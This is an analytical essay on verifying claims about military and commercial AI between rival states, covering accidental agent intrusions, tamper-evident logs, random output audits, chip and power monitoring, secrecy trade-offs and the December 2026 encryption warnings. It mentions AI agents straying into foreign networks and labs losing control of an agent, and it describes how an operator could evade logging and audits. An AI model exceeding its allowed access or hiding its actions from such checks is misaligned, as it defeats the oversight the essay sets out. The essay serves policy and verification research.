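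Research on drones suggests that this fear is realistic. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his later work, reports his argument that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, making conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. AI agents in computer networks also put no crew at risk, and losing one costs less than losing a drone.

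Repeated incidents need a different calculation, because the number of intrusions is itself evidence. Under the assumptions of the worked example, each claim of malfunction slightly lowers suspicion, so a government that applied the same calculation to five intrusions in a row by the same state would wrongly lower its suspicion each time, to about 7% after the fifth. If real accidents reached a particular defence ministry once a year on average, and independently of each other, chance alone would produce five or more in a single year only about once in 270 years.

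AI accidents often share a cause. OpenAI's agents reached four Australian public bodies, and a faulty model used by thousands of customers could cause dozens of intrusions in a week. Investigators should therefore count separate faults rather than intrusions, and look at where the agents went. Agents that stray by accident should reach the networks of tax offices and libraries as well as those of missile commands. If the intrusions a state calls accidents keep happening in places that would interest its intelligence services, its explanation is much less credible. Two governments could review a record of these incidents at a regular meeting, as American and Soviet naval officers did with photographs of near collisions.

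It can still be wise to accept an excuse that is probably false. A government that publicly calls an intrusion an attack may feel obliged to retaliate, whereas calling it an accident lets both sides step back without humiliation. Russia's decision to ignore its lost drone in 2015 had a similar effect. Accepting a doubtful excuse calms the situation now at the risk of more probing later. That makes sense when two fleets are facing each other, but not when tensions are low.

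The bargain improves if the sender faces consequences even when everyone believes the incident was an accident. The two governments could agree that, regardless of intent, the sender will pay for repairs, explain what went wrong and suspend the system until it has fixed the fault. An honest state would mind these terms less than a state that planned to pass off repeated attacks as accidents. But the sender could still keep information the agent collected, such as a map of the power grid, so the victim should change its passwords and reconfigure whatever the agent saw, even if it believes the apology.

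## Verification: checking what another state says about its AI

Verification means checking whether another party's statements are true or its commitments are being kept. Hard evidence that an intrusion was accidental will persuade a government far more than an excuse alone, but most of that evidence is on the suspected state's computers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, an ideal check would also protect both sides' most important secrets.

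Outsiders can check some statements about AI in minutes and others hardly at all. The table lists four, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim | Who could check it | With what | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has been stopped | The victim at once, inspectors later | The victim's own network traffic; power cut-offs; wiped memory | Whether copies are running elsewhere |
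| This event was a malfunction | The victim's investigators, if the operator helps | Logs, instructions, earlier fault reports | What the people behind the agent wanted |
| No training run exceeds an agreed size | Intelligence agencies and inspectors | Satellite images, chip records, power and network sensors | Whether there are hidden data centres |
| No AI can launch our nuclear weapons | Nobody outside the state, with any confidence | Descriptions of procedures, spies, defectors | Nearly everything |

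The victim of an intrusion can see for itself whether the agent is still active in its network, which is the most urgent part of the first claim. Checking any stronger claim requires access to the machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which operators switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and the inspectors then check continuously that the chips stay off. Inspectors can also verify that a machine's memory has been wiped. They send enough random data to fill the memory and then request it back, and a machine that can return all of it has no room left for the old model. But this check doesn't cover other machines, and thousands of people may hold copies of an open-weight model.

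The claim of malfunction combines a statement about software, which logs can support, with a statement about people's intentions, which they largely cannot.

The third and fourth claims are negative, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that negative claims are harder to prove. One good record can show that a company trained a model, but to show that nobody in the country trained a larger one, a government has to account for every computer that could have done it. Outsiders can at least look for the buildings and electricity that training at the largest scale needs.

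A small AI model on an ordinary computer could be enough to launch a missile, and launch systems are among the most secret equipment a state owns. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. This was broader than Xi's 2024 statement with Joe Biden, which covered nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Even an honest declaration that humans are in charge would leave a gap, because an officer who always follows a machine's advice has only formal control.

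### Why counting worked for missiles

Satellite photographs are less useful for checking a state's claims about its AI than they were for counting missile launchers. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s limited launchers that each side could photograph from orbit. Silos took a long time to dig, stayed in place and had no civilian use, so analysts could count them. The owner of an AI model, by contrast, can copy it in minutes. A photograph of a data centre shows the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are answering a retailer's customers or planning an air strike.

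Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a general theory of why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. They look at two properties:

- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they put it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. If it is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.
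- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others.

The two properties give four combinations.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections needed, and states can accept them: nuclear material |
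| Many uses | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

Missiles moved between these groups. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on them, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become bigger and flew from well-known sites, while the military had moved its missiles into silos. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreements. Historians often credit better satellites for this. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, and they cite American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 that support their argument.

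Weapons in orbit became harder to identify as spacecraft gained new abilities. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions. A decade later, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one of them the Soviet side wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one.

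Nuclear power shows that states will accept intrusive inspections of a technology when they can't otherwise tell whether its use is civilian or military. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Governments could accept inspectors at nuclear plants because the inspectors would learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

The study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, because some technologies changed groups. The researchers scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory and none as contradicting it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same two people judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and five episodes were neutral. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles, which few governments are likely ever to have wanted to ban.

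AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, but they place it in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems look alike from the outside, and the evidence of their purpose is in code that states will not show because it could reveal so much else. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that arms control for AI faces insurmountable problems.

That conclusion seems right for "military AI" as a whole but too pessimistic for some narrower rules. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to everyone, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide which runs were military. They would still have to find the computers, and the operator would still have secrets to protect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding the dead zone by regulating what states do rather than what they own. Another state can observe a drone's distance from a ship or an agent's entry into a network without inspecting any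 code. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage. A channel for AI incidents has this drawback anyway, because most of its messages concern something that has already happened.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An operator that claims its AI agent malfunctioned could edit the records of the agent's instructions and actions before handing them over. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the edits.

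The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the file can calculate the fingerprint, but nobody can in practice work out the file from the fingerprint or produce a second file that matches it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop produces a string beginning ef537f25.

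Suppose the software firm in the power-grid example logs everything its agents do. It calculates a fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so the entries form a chain. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Time (UTC) | Log entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | Task from customer: compare electricity prices in five countries | 4c1e |
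| 03:10 | Agent enters the power company's control network | a907 |
| 03:12 | Agent changes a setting on a transformer | 5d33 |

The check then works like this:

1. Every hour the firm sends its latest fingerprint to the notification centres of both countries. It sends 4c1e at 03:00 and 5d33 at 04:00. The recipients learn nothing about the firm's business from these.
2. At 06:35 the firm's government warns the victim's government about the intrusion, which asks for the log.
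3. The firm hands over the three entries.
4. The victim's engineers run the same hash function on the entries and compare the results with the fingerprints their government received at 03:00 and 04:00.

If the fingerprints match, the firm has not changed the entries since it sent them. If the customer's real instruction had been to map the control network and the firm rewrote it at 06:00, the new text would give a different fingerprint, say 91b2, but the victim's government would already hold 4c1e. The change would also alter every later fingerprint in the chain. The timing matters because the firm committed itself to a version of the instruction ten minutes before the agent entered the network.

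An outsider could guess a short entry and check the guess by hashing it, so the firm adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it and reveals the number only when it reveals the entry. A firm with thousands of agents can also combine their fingerprints into a single one in a hash tree, and later reveal only the branch for the agent in question.

The log can help clear an honest operator, but it is less useful for proving deception. Matching fingerprints show that nobody altered the log after 03:00, but an intelligence service planning an intrusion could have recorded an innocent task from the start. It could also run the agent on a computer that keeps no log, or run a second agent alongside the one it discloses. The victim can catch some of this by checking its own records for actions missing from the operator's log, which the operator would need to explain.

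Interest in such records extends beyond the West. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, also lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the main types of mechanism. No rival governments exchange fingerprints of AI logs today, but the mathematics is old and sending a few characters an hour would cost almost nothing. The main expense would be persuading companies to keep complete logs.

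### Checking the log without reading all of it

A government that wants to check another's AI when there has been no incident has to choose which records to examine, whereas the victim of an incident knows which hour of the log to ask for. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a procedure for this. The verifier's equipment hashes and signs each output of the operator's model, and the operator checks that the equipment sends out nothing else. The operator keeps the inputs for an agreed period. The verifier alone chooses which outputs to audit, and does so thousands of times a day.

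Random audits of AI outputs can detect frequent violations, so they suit rules about what a data centre mostly does, but they will almost never find a single action that starts a crisis. If a fraction *f* of the outputs breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of outputs in violation, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching one. If the only violation is one output in a million, such as an order to break into a power grid, 5,000 checks give only about a 0.5% chance of finding it.

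An audit must also show that the data are genuine without revealing them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) outlines one solution. The operator's hardware produces fingerprints of its work as it runs. Later, the operator takes the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Computers there check that the data match the fingerprints, run the verifier's tests and release only the result. The verifier can also keep its tests secret, so the operator can't prepare for them.

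Nobody has built such a centre for two rival states, but OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a simpler version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each party inspected the code and then ran it on data that the others could not see. The demonstration used the kind of protection that chipmakers build into their newest products for commercial customers. Harack thinks this protection is good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China.

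A related problem is proving which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then attach to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it. After an incident, such a proof could show that the agent was the tested commercial product and not a version altered for spying. The proof has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A company would hardly accept that overhead for everything its agents do, but it might for a few disputed outputs if it had kept the inputs.

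### Watching chips and data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the third claim, about the size of training runs, which is used as a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this proxy because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about danger itself.

The amount of computing in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable estimate of the share it achieves in practice. A site with 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

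A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁵ operations, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in the same 290 days and could fit in an ordinary-looking building.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as training needs less computing. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus on supervising data centres that inspectors already know about. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and concentrating on large sites, had located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could surely locate more, and a chip that Epoch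 AI hasn't located is not necessarily hidden. New chips are easier to follow, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and their essential parts.

For known data centres, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle do the whole job if the others failed. Three are technical:

- security features in the chips that record what they have run
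- network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use

The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and spying. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues warned that operators would probably be able to get round the technical layers until much more research had been done. Engineers have since begun to build some of the parts.

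*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides the clearest result so far. Training a model and running a finished one draw power in different patterns. Kimpson measured the current flowing to an AI chip with a coil around the supply, recorded 23.4 hours of activity, and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

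It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a sensor that performed like this, inspectors would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the readings before accusing anyone. A worse weakness is that the detector learns from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may later miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves.

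Other teams are testing whole systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record what goes in and out, and separate computers repeat part of the work to check that the results match. AI chips do not always give identical answers to the same calculation, so the comparison has to allow for small differences without leaving room to cheat. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed on racks of H100 chips where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

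The table separates what people can use now from what they have only tested or proposed.

| Method | What it could check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Anything that staff know | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Power sensor | Whether a chip is training a model | Worked in an experiment |
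| Proof of which model answered | Which model produced an output | Working prototype, very slow |
| Network taps and repeated work | Whether machines did what the operator declared | Pilot on one rack |
| Tests on data that stay private | Properties of a model or its data | Demonstrated between friendly organisations |
| Neutral data centre | The same, for state secrets | Proposal |
| Chips redesigned for verification | Everything a chip has run | Proposal |

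Governments could use the technical methods to check either that chips only run permitted models or that training stays within a limit, a distinction Lui (2026) draws in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. The first is probably easier but would mean stopping all training on the monitored chips, so Lui cautions against putting most of the effort there.

Hardly any of this would help the engineers at the power company. Baker and colleagues limited their study to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A single agent needs so little computing that its activity would fall within a power sensor's margin of error. With a perfect system for monitoring data centres, Washington could therefore confirm that China had kept to a limit on training but learn nothing about who had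 broken into a bank. Governments that want to verify incident reports should fund logs first.

### Inspectors, insiders and spies

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty that states signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

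Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, companies keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office can ask for access when the evidence looks wrong. Inspections would raise the same problem as in 1963, since access that reassures one side also lets it spy on the other. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, because a state that hopes to win outright has no reason to give warning.

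Inspections after an incident could be much narrower. The victim state's experts might spend a day at the company, question the engineers who ran the agent, and read the relevant part of the log on site, without taking anything away. An agreement could specify in advance whom investigators may interview and about what, so that a refusal like Iraq's after the attack on the USS *Stark* would at least violate the agreement. States would probably accept such inspections at a software firm but refuse them at a military cyber unit, which limits their value in the cases that matter most.

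Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie. A large training project involves many employees, any of whom might talk, but an operation with one AI agent might involve only five intelligence officers whose careers depend on keeping quiet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and adds sting operations and automated code reviews to the usual methods. The risks to informants vary widely between countries, though a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to an international office and an American who revealed a classified programme could both go to prison.

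States trust their own intelligence more than any other method of verification, because they control it. Their spies may already know whether a rival ordered an intrusion, from reading its messages or recruiting its staff. But a government can rarely show this evidence to anyone else without losing the source, so it can convince its own ministers much more easily than its public or a third country. A government that falsely claims an accident cannot know what the victim's spies have learned, which gives it a modest reason to tell the truth.

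### Whether unverified promises are worth anything

Most confidence-building measures for AI, including the Political Declaration and the summit texts, have no verification. Supporters can argue that this makes the measures possible, because they need no inspectors, reveal no secrets, and states lose little if a partner cheats. Some successful treaties have also had no inspections, including the Outer Space Treaty and the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers.

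Sceptics think a promise nobody can check is worthless. Dong writes that an open safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, however sincere it is. The sceptics' best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme until the Cold War was over.

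The naval and space treaties do not really support the optimists, because states verified them with their own intelligence. The treaties worked without inspectors because cheating was visible. Observers could recognise a battleship in a shipyard by its heavy guns and armour, for example. Most AI software is closer to a germ-weapons laboratory, which looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

Many confidence-building measures concern conduct that the other side can observe, such as the distance a rival's drones keep from a ship. A power company warned about an AI agent in its systems can check the addresses in the warning against its own records, and can tell whether the agent left when the sender said it did. Other measures are useful even if the partner is lying. If China gives the United States a method for testing whether agents obey their instructions, American engineers can try it on their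 own agents, whatever Chinese companies do with it.

Nobody can verify the promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but a leader has strong reasons of his own not to hand the decision to a machine. The promise may also help officials who want to resist such a system at home. Still, a rival would be mistaken to plan its own nuclear forces on the assumption that the promise holds. A promise not to plant AI agents in each other's power grids would do harm if it led engineers to stop looking for them, because intelligence agencies have a strong incentive to break it and a good chance of not being caught.

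An unverified measure is worth having when the other side can observe the conduct, when the state has its own reasons to comply, or when the recipient loses little by being deceived. Verification is justified mainly when none of these is true. States can also add verification after they start observing a limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime. During the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on seismic estimates that many seismologists thought were too high. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. This Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo presents as a model for AI, supported the seismologists' view, and the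 two governments later agreed on a verification protocol.

The Soviet Union had apparently kept an unverified promise for years with little credit. An AI version of the experiment would be far cheaper than a nuclear explosion. American and Chinese engineers could add real but harmless agents and test networks to the two-team exercise on claims of malfunction, exchanging fingerprints beforehand and logs afterwards. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

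## Secrecy: what states and companies can afford to reveal

Evidence makes a claim of malfunction easier to believe, but it can also help a rival attack the system. Suppose an army uses an AI system to plan its deliveries. A hacker sends the system a forged message, which causes it to send fuel trucks towards a disputed border, and the rival on the other side puts its artillery on alert. The army wants to explain that its software made a mistake, and it would be more convincing if it named the model, the network and the forged message. But those details would also show the rival how to misdirect the trucks itself.

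A full report on the trucks could give away three kinds of secret:

- **A capability.** The rival would learn that the army lets software move fuel without an officer's approval, and so how fast it can supply an offensive.
- **A weakness.** The rival would learn that a forged message in a certain format can redirect the trucks.
- **A source.** If the army knows about the forgery because it taps the rival's telephones, quoting the evidence would tell the rival which telephones to stop using.

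A weakness loses most of its value to an enemy once engineers repair it, so a state can often reveal it after the repair. A government may permanently lose an intelligence source the first time it publicly uses information from that source. States sometimes want rivals to know about a capability, which is why they hold military parades, but they prefer to choose when to reveal it.

Revealing a weakness is especially risky when the AI is dual-use. A rival that hears that a commercial model failed can buy access to the same model, or download it if the weights are open, and look for other messages that fool it. A rival that hears about a fault in a missile's guidance can't do the same, because it has no missile to experiment on. Banks and hospitals that use the model may also have the same weakness, even though they had no part in the original failure.

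### Why openness can make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out a general theory of this problem. Their argument has six steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from a deal in which one holds back from arming and the other rewards it.
2. The state that holds back could cheat in secret. The other will keep to the deal only if it has a good enough chance of catching this.
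3. Sometimes its own spies and satellites give it that chance. If they don't, the first state has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors.
4. Inspectors see more than they came for. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.
5. The inspecting state cannot make a binding promise not to use this knowledge, so the other state will accept only as much openness as it can safely afford.
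6. A deal is therefore possible only if the least openness that reassures one side is no more than the most that is safe for the other.

The second step can be written as an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward that a cheat would lose if caught, *G* is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

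(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss. It includes λ because new weapons come to light once a state has them. With invented values of λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the right side is 4, and τ must be at least one third. If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always agree on inspections good enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was. But inspections that catch a third of all attempts might also reveal so much about the state's air defences that the rival would do better to attack, which would make a deal impossible.

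Coe and Vaynman's main modern example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. They argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. But Saddam also obstructed the inspectors because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

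Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. Coe and Vaynman also find this trade-off between verification and secrecy in nearly every Cold War negotiation. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries, though they do not claim that the trade-off caused all of it.

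### The same test for an AI incident

A government reporting an incident can usually reassure a rival by revealing less than permanent inspections would require. In the truck case, the rival mainly needs to know that the trucks will turn round. The army can say where and when they will stop, and the rival can watch them do it without learning the model's name.

The power-grid intrusion is harder. The victim cannot be sure it has found everything the agent touched, so it will want to know which model ran, what it did and how it got in. If a software firm's agent got in through a flaw in the victim's network, the firm's government loses little by explaining the flaw. But if the agent belonged to an army, explaining the flaw would deprive the army of a tool it may want to use again.

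Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place, the armed forces own the site, or the government is generally secretive. A firm that serves only shops can show investigators more than a firm that also serves an army, even if the same model caused the same accident at both. The theory also implies that China would reveal less than the United States after an equally innocent accident, because the Chinese government has more to hide from foreigners and from its own public. American officials should therefore be slow to treat a short Chinese message as a sign of guilt.

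### The disclosure dilemma

Secrecy also restrains governments that learn of other states' accidents and violations. If American spies inside a foreign laboratory discovered that its staff had lost control of an agent, Washington could warn the countries in the agent's path, but the warning might expose the spies.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to expose violations of international rules but hold back to protect their intelligence sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it while keeping it secret. In a closed meeting in February 1993, for example, American officials showed the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) satellite photographs of suspicious North Korean sites. The board demanded access to the sites, but North Korea refused.

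Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports the theory directly, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had ended.

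Sharing intelligence with an international organisation has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson note that it gives well-informed states quiet influence over the organisation, since they choose what to pass on. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control but warns that agencies may lose their sources and that contact with spies can damage inspectors, as it did in the UN mission in Iraq.

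Publicity can be harmful even when no source is at risk. In a companion article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A public list of every AI intrusion into a government network might have the same effect and persuade ministries that they should be using agents of their own.

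A government can also pass on a warning without the evidence behind it. American intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" people they believe someone plans to kill, with exceptions to protect sources. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that extremists were planning to attack large gatherings in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Withholding the evidence protected the source, but it meant Russia had to take the warning on trust, and the two governments did not trust each other.

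### Locks, laboratories and software flaws

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons this was possible. Each side was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without authority, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

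The United States later decided against giving the locks to Pakistan, partly because of legal restrictions. The locks had become more sophisticated by then, and Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons. A state is therefore more likely to accept an idea that its own engineers can implement than a finished device from a rival.

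The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states protect secrets during inspections. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state. Under "managed access", the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit sample tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. Inspectors can choose at random which rooms to enter, and the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

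Investigators of an AI incident could work in much the same way. They would give the operator a list of addresses and times, and software that both sides had examined would search the logs and return only the matching entries. The chemical precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because no state is known to have requested one of these short-notice inspections and governments have tried out the procedure mainly in exercises.

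Computer security has a precedent in everyday use, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Secrecy protects users while the maker works on the repair, and the deadline keeps the maker from putting it off. In 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to websites. Software makers worked on it in secret for months and released their repairs together. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for another month, but one of them worked out the flaw in less than two weeks. Revealing only that a weakness exists can therefore help a capable rival find it.

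Engineers report software flaws across borders, but governments sometimes object. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the US-based Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and Apache repaired it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Under a rule that took effect that September, software makers must tell the ministry about flaws within 48 hours. A foreign company that reports a flaw to a Chinese maker therefore has to assume that the Chinese state will learn of it before the repair is ready.

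### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In early December 2026, governments had to warn the public about weaknesses in encryption that nobody could repair within 90 days. Encryption scrambles data using mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. "Post-quantum" encryption uses different problems, chosen to withstand quantum computers, which may one day solve the older ones.

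| Date | What the public learned | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some encryption in use | The companies, the algorithms and how bad the damage was |
| 3 December | A British official called the discovery "new" and "valid" | The algorithms, the discoverer and whether an attacker would need a quantum computer |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

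Three American agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, one of the three, the NSA (2026), called them a "significant threat" in combination with quantum computing. It told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. A danger can be serious without being immediate, so the two descriptions are compatible, but many readers found them confusing.

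The timing made this worse, because Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical quantum attack against some of the new post-quantum methods, and the American agencies did not make clear whether they were referring to it. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Rumours online went much further, and people feared that the common methods RSA and elliptic curves were broken and that banks were days from disaster (CyberScoop, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents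 no ‘immediate threat’*).

AI played a part in the discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press report, credits the models themselves. Neither account explains how much the researchers guided the models.

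The warning was useful even though it did not name the weakness, because there was a general remedy. The companies said that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses, so an organisation that adopts them is protected even if it never learns what was wrong with the old ones. The NSA also told organisations to list all the encryption they use and to begin with equipment whose built-in software is hard to update. But organisations could not tell which systems to replace first, or whether messages that an enemy had already recorded were at risk. By 6 December nobody had said publicly whether the discoveries only weakened the affected methods or broke them.

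Some recipients may have learned more from what the companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, and an American executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 or 2031 for theirs. The companies know the details, so their hurry may mean that the danger is nearer than the official dates suggest, but software companies can also move faster than governments.

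Washington told Britain about the discovery through classified channels. A rival such as China had only the public statements, and good reason to distrust them. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so officials in Beijing could not tell whether it was withholding the details to protect the internet or to keep reading Chinese messages. They also learned that AI could find such weaknesses, which might encourage them to look for the same ones.

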